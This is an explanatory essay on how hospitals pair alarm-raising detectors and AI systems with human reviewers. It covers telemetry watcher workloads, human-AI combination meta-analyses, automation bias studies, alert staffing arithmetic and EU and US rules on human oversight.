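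The decline in vigilance may also be smaller than its reputation suggests. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* found that lapses of attention and a drift towards answering "no" had only modest effects on what people reported, partly because the changes offset each other. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), however, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology in *Advances in vigilance research*.

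The evidence is good enough to justify having a machine do the monitoring, but it applies better to a technician in front of a bank of screens than to a ward nurse. Ward nurses face interruptions every few minutes, and interruptions restored performance in Mackworth's experiment. Nurses miss events mostly because they are in another room.

### Central monitoring rooms

Many hospitals use monitor watchers, who watch telemetry patients' screens and contact the nurse when something looks wrong. They often sit on another floor or in another building. *Use of Monitor Watchers in Hospitals* (2017) cites a survey in which 47% of 3,744 respondents worked in hospitals that had them. One watcher may follow from 16 to 72 patients, according to a trial registration, Veeva's *Effect of Monitoring System Design on Response Time to Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

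Segall, Hobbs and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry*, tested how the number of patients a person monitors affects response time. They randomly assigned 42 telemetry technicians and cardiac nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The screens showed real recordings, and participants also documented events and made phone calls, as they would at work. Then a simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation. The more patients participants were watching, the longer they took to report it. Those with 48 patients failed to report it within 20 seconds significantly more often than any other group.

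The trial had only eight or nine people at each load, too few to identify a safe maximum. It does show that the watcher's attention is limited even when a monitor is running.

At the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group in Ohio, each technician in the monitoring room also watched up to 48 patients, according to Cardiovascular Business, and lead technicians supervised. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* describes the first 13 months, from March 2014. The room monitored 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, or about 17 per unit per day. Around 42% of the notifications came from problems such as failed leads and lost signals, according to *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring*, so about 10 per unit per day were about the patient.

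The clinic's main result is that its monitoring room gave accurate notice of 79% of serious events. That is 772 of the 979 emergency team calls in which the patient's heart rate or rhythm had changed within the previous hour. The team had 3,243 calls in all, so the room gave accurate notice of 24% of them. Watchers can't be blamed for missing a change that never appeared on the trace, but a hospital that expects a monitoring room to foresee most emergencies will be disappointed.

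The numbers also don't support the claim that the room "saves lives." There were 126 cardiac arrests in the 13 months before it opened and 122 in the 13 months after, and chance alone would often produce a bigger difference. The clinic points out that staff resuscitated 25 of the 27 patients (93%) who arrested after a direct call from the room to the emergency team, compared with a national survival rate of about 24%. But the 93% is the share of patients whose hearts restarted, some of whom may have died later, and all 27 already had a team on the way. The clinic can fairly claim that it monitored 15.5% fewer low-risk patients a week without a rise in arrests.

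The notification still has to reach someone who can act. Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, staged simulated arrhythmias on two units in each of three hospitals. Responses were faster when the people watching the monitors sat on the unit, and slower when nurses felt busier. Experience made no difference. Responses were also faster when the watchers contacted the nurse through an intermediary rather than directly. But in an earlier comparison of two hospitals, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Simulations for Comparing Remote Telemetry Monitoring Systems* (2018), the hospital with the more direct route was faster. The hospitals differed in many other ways, so neither study settles how many people should relay a notification. Perhaps an intermediary helps when they can see which nurse is free.

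In some emergencies, a detector may do better without a human reviewer. *In hospital cardiac arrest* compared staff with a device that recognises ventricular fibrillation and delivers a shock by itself, using 18 simulated emergencies for each. Staff took an average of 76 seconds to respond to the rhythm and 169 seconds to give a shock, while the device took 8 and 38 seconds. Waiting for a person therefore delayed the shock by more than two minutes, in a condition where the treatment is standard and urgent. A simulation can't show how often the device would shock a patient who didn't need it, which is the reason for wanting a person there.

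### What each of them knows

A nurse at the bedside can see that a patient is brushing his teeth while the monitor reports a deadly heart rhythm. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, notes that false alarms are so frequent that many need a qualified clinician to look at the patient. Nurses in the children's hospital videos also seem to have recognised the few actionable alarms.

A reviewer who works remotely loses most of this advantage because she sees the same trace as the software. Hospitals that move reviewers off the ward to give them more time also take away some of the context that made their judgment useful.

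The detector can also have information that the person lacks. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Goettl, a US nursing leader, gives Hagland (2026) the example of a heart rate that rises from 87 to 92 to 107 to 125 over six hours. A fixed limit might trigger an alarm only at the last reading. A model can track the rise and combine it with a borderline fever and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

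So the detector and the reviewer have different information, at least when the reviewer can reach the patient. That doesn't by itself show that they make better decisions together.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured a person alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The tasks ranged well beyond medicine. To make experiments with different scales comparable, the paper reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

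| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI help than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together beat either one alone when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

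Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. If the errors were independent, at least one partner would be right about 95% of the bird pictures and 88% of the reviews, so there was plenty of room for improvement on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are weak at a task are also weak at knowing when to trust the AI.

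This suggests that a detector and a reviewer need more than different errors to do better together. Different errors make improvement possible, but the reviewer still has to recognise which of the two is wrong.

It is less clear how far these poor results apply to hospitals. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which resembles responding to an alert. But in most of the experiments the person and the AI both judged every case, whereas on a ward the detector monitors the patients and a person judges only what it flags. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this kind of division, with the AI doing only the parts it is clearly better at, but just 3 of the 106 experiments tested it. The average effect in those 3 was positive (+0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on (−0.42 to 0.87).

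Comparing the pair with the better partner alone is also a stricter test than the choice a hospital faces. Nobody can watch every patient continuously, so relying on a person alone isn't an option, and the gain of 0.64 over people alone may be nearer to what a ward could expect. The better partner is also hard to identify before the experiment. In small studies, some of the partners that score higher will have done so by luck, which makes the pair look slightly worse than it is.

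The negative average matters most where a hospital could leave out the human reviewer. It could send every alert straight to a response team, as the New Jersey hospitals did, or have a remote nurse screen alerts first, as with the Advance Alert Monitor. The studies of those systems didn't compare the two arrangements, so they can't show whether the remote nurse removes more false alerts than true ones.

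Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments were unfair to people. They reexamined the same 74 papers and found that a typical participant did one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

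Pairs did somewhat better with feedback (g of +0.12) than without it (−0.17), though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its output (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without), but the +0.30 comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the others in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge.

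The finding is still plausible, and it fits the interviews at Duke, where the nurses, who received figures on the programme's results, trusted the model more than the physicians, who didn't. Feedback is harder to provide in a hospital than in a laboratory. If a nurse responds to a sepsis alert and the patient recovers, she can't tell whether she prevented sepsis or answered a false alert. Berger and colleagues warn that learning suffers when feedback is noisy or late.

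### Following the detector when it is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when other available evidence contradicts it. It can lead a clinician to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the first kind in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to classify breast images alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. Experience made the drop smaller, but it was still large even though the radiologists could see the images themselves.

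A detector's failure to raise an alarm can mislead a reviewer as badly as a false alarm. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested mammogram readers on cancers that software for marking suspicious areas had failed to mark. Readers with the software found about half as many of these cancers as readers without it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues found that medical students overlooked more prescribing errors when an alert system failed to warn them than when they had no alert system.

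These tests used images and prescriptions, and the balance between the two errors is probably different in monitoring. Nurses have good reason to doubt alarms and to trust a quiet monitor, so the greater worry is that they will miss a problem when the monitor fails to sound an alarm. In the simulated drone flights, busy pilots caught far fewer failures with a detector that tended to miss them than with no detector.

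The main protection against events the detector misses is a check that happens whether or not it has sounded, such as a nurse's scheduled round of vital signs. A hospital that stops these rounds because its patients wear monitors loses its best chance of finding those events.

### A staffing calculation

The reviewer's workload is the number of alerts per hour multiplied by the minutes each check takes. The figures in the table below are illustrative, except the filter's effect, which comes from a real product. Suppose a remote nurse covers 40 patients, each of whom produces one alert every two hours. She needs 2.5 minutes per alert to open the record, look at the trace and sometimes phone the ward. Breaks, handovers and notes leave her 45 minutes in each hour for checks.

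| | Alerts per hour | Minutes per check | Work per hour | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 patients | 20 | 2.5 | 50 min | 45 min |
| 30 patients | 15 | 2.5 | 37.5 min | 45 min |
| 40 patients, filter removes 43% of alerts | 11.4 | 2.5 | 28.5 min | 45 min |
| The same filter, but harder checks | 11.4 | 4 | 45.6 min | 45 min |

A reviewer monitoring 40 patients receives 20 alerts an hour and can check 18. If she takes them in order, she is 16 alerts behind after eight hours, and a new alert waits about 53 minutes. If she skips the alerts she can't get to, choosing them at random, she misses a tenth of the true alerts.

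On average, the reviewer can keep up with alerts from thirty patients. But alerts don't arrive evenly, and if they come at random, more than 18 will arrive in about 18% of hours. Even when the queue is short, a patient can go into cardiac arrest while the reviewer is in the middle of another check, so the most urgent alarms must be able to interrupt her.

The time each check takes matters as much as the number of alerts, and it varies widely. *Implantable cardiac monitors* timed nine people who review heart recordings sent from devices under patients' skin. They averaged 34 seconds per recording, but the rate ranged from 27 recordings an hour at one hospital to 150 at another. At 34 seconds each, the nurse's 20 alerts would take 11 minutes. If each alert needed a ten-minute visit to the bedside, they would take 200 minutes, and the hospital would need more than four nurses.

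The same study estimated that an AI filter would cut review time by 43%, from 23 to 13.1 minutes a day per 100 patients. The last row of the table shows how such a saving could disappear. A filter removes the easiest cases first, so the remaining ones may take longer to check. A hospital should time the checks again after installing a filter.

### Objections and replies

Screening alerts may only move the work to somebody else. *Human-centered digital ecosystem* (Ren, Qu and Sun, 2026) argues that badly designed systems create extra checking and can pass the burden to another occupational group. The paper offers no new data, but the Cleveland figures illustrate the concern. Each unit there received 17 notifications a day, but this relied on technicians with up to 48 patients each, and nurses still had to reattach the leads. The counterargument is that a dedicated reviewer does the work with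 fewer interruptions than a ward nurse could. Researchers have measured the time a filter saves the people who review recordings, but the studies here don't add up the hours across everyone involved, so they don't show whether the total work falls.

A filter or remote reviewer can also hide an alarm that a nurse would have responded to at once, for example because she knew that the patient's oxygen had never dropped before. Tests on stored recordings measure how many true alarms a filter silences, and the best filters silence few, but these tests can't measure how many of the silenced alarms a nurse would have acted on. A hospital could find out more by showing silenced alarms on a screen without sound and having someone examine a random sample every week. This would reveal mistakes, but too late to help some of the patients.

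Most evidence on skill loss comes from other areas of medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. It is unknown whether nurses become worse at noticing a deteriorating patient, and this is harder to test because few hospitals would switch off their monitors for a study. Regular practice without the detector is the obvious remedy, but its benefit for monitoring is unproven.

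In some ways the most troubling objection is that a reviewer with no time to review does more to shield the hospital from blame than to protect patients. If a hospital gives one person 60 patients to watch and she misses an arrhythmia, the incident report will probably record a human error. Shah and Senapati cite an analysis in which nearly all the telemetry incidents that led to death or severe temporary harm involved people or procedures rather than the monitoring technology. They also attribute about 47% of reported events to human error, but that figure includes battery failures and badly connected leads. They regard the lack of minimum staffing rules for central stations as a basic gap in policy.

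Shah and Senapati propose backup watchers, automatic escalation when nobody responds, and devices that let the nurse reply. They describe the full scheme as untested, and only part of it has supporting evidence. In controlled evaluations, replacing one-way pagers with two-way devices raised the share of messages with a confirmed response from as little as 19% to as much as 100%.

### What the law requires

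Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

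AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to December 2, 2027 for other high-risk AI, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

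US law treats human review differently. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. This exemption doesn't cover software that analyses a signal such as an ECG. In 2022 guidance, the FDA also excluded software that raises urgent alarms, including for sepsis, from the exemption, partly because clinicians are more likely to show automation bias when they have little time to think. The agency revised that guidance in January 2026 to give more leeway to some software that offers a single recommendation.

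European law therefore requires human review, while in the United States human review can exempt some software from regulation. Neither law sets a maximum number of alerts or patients per reviewer, so each hospital has to work out how many reviewers it needs.
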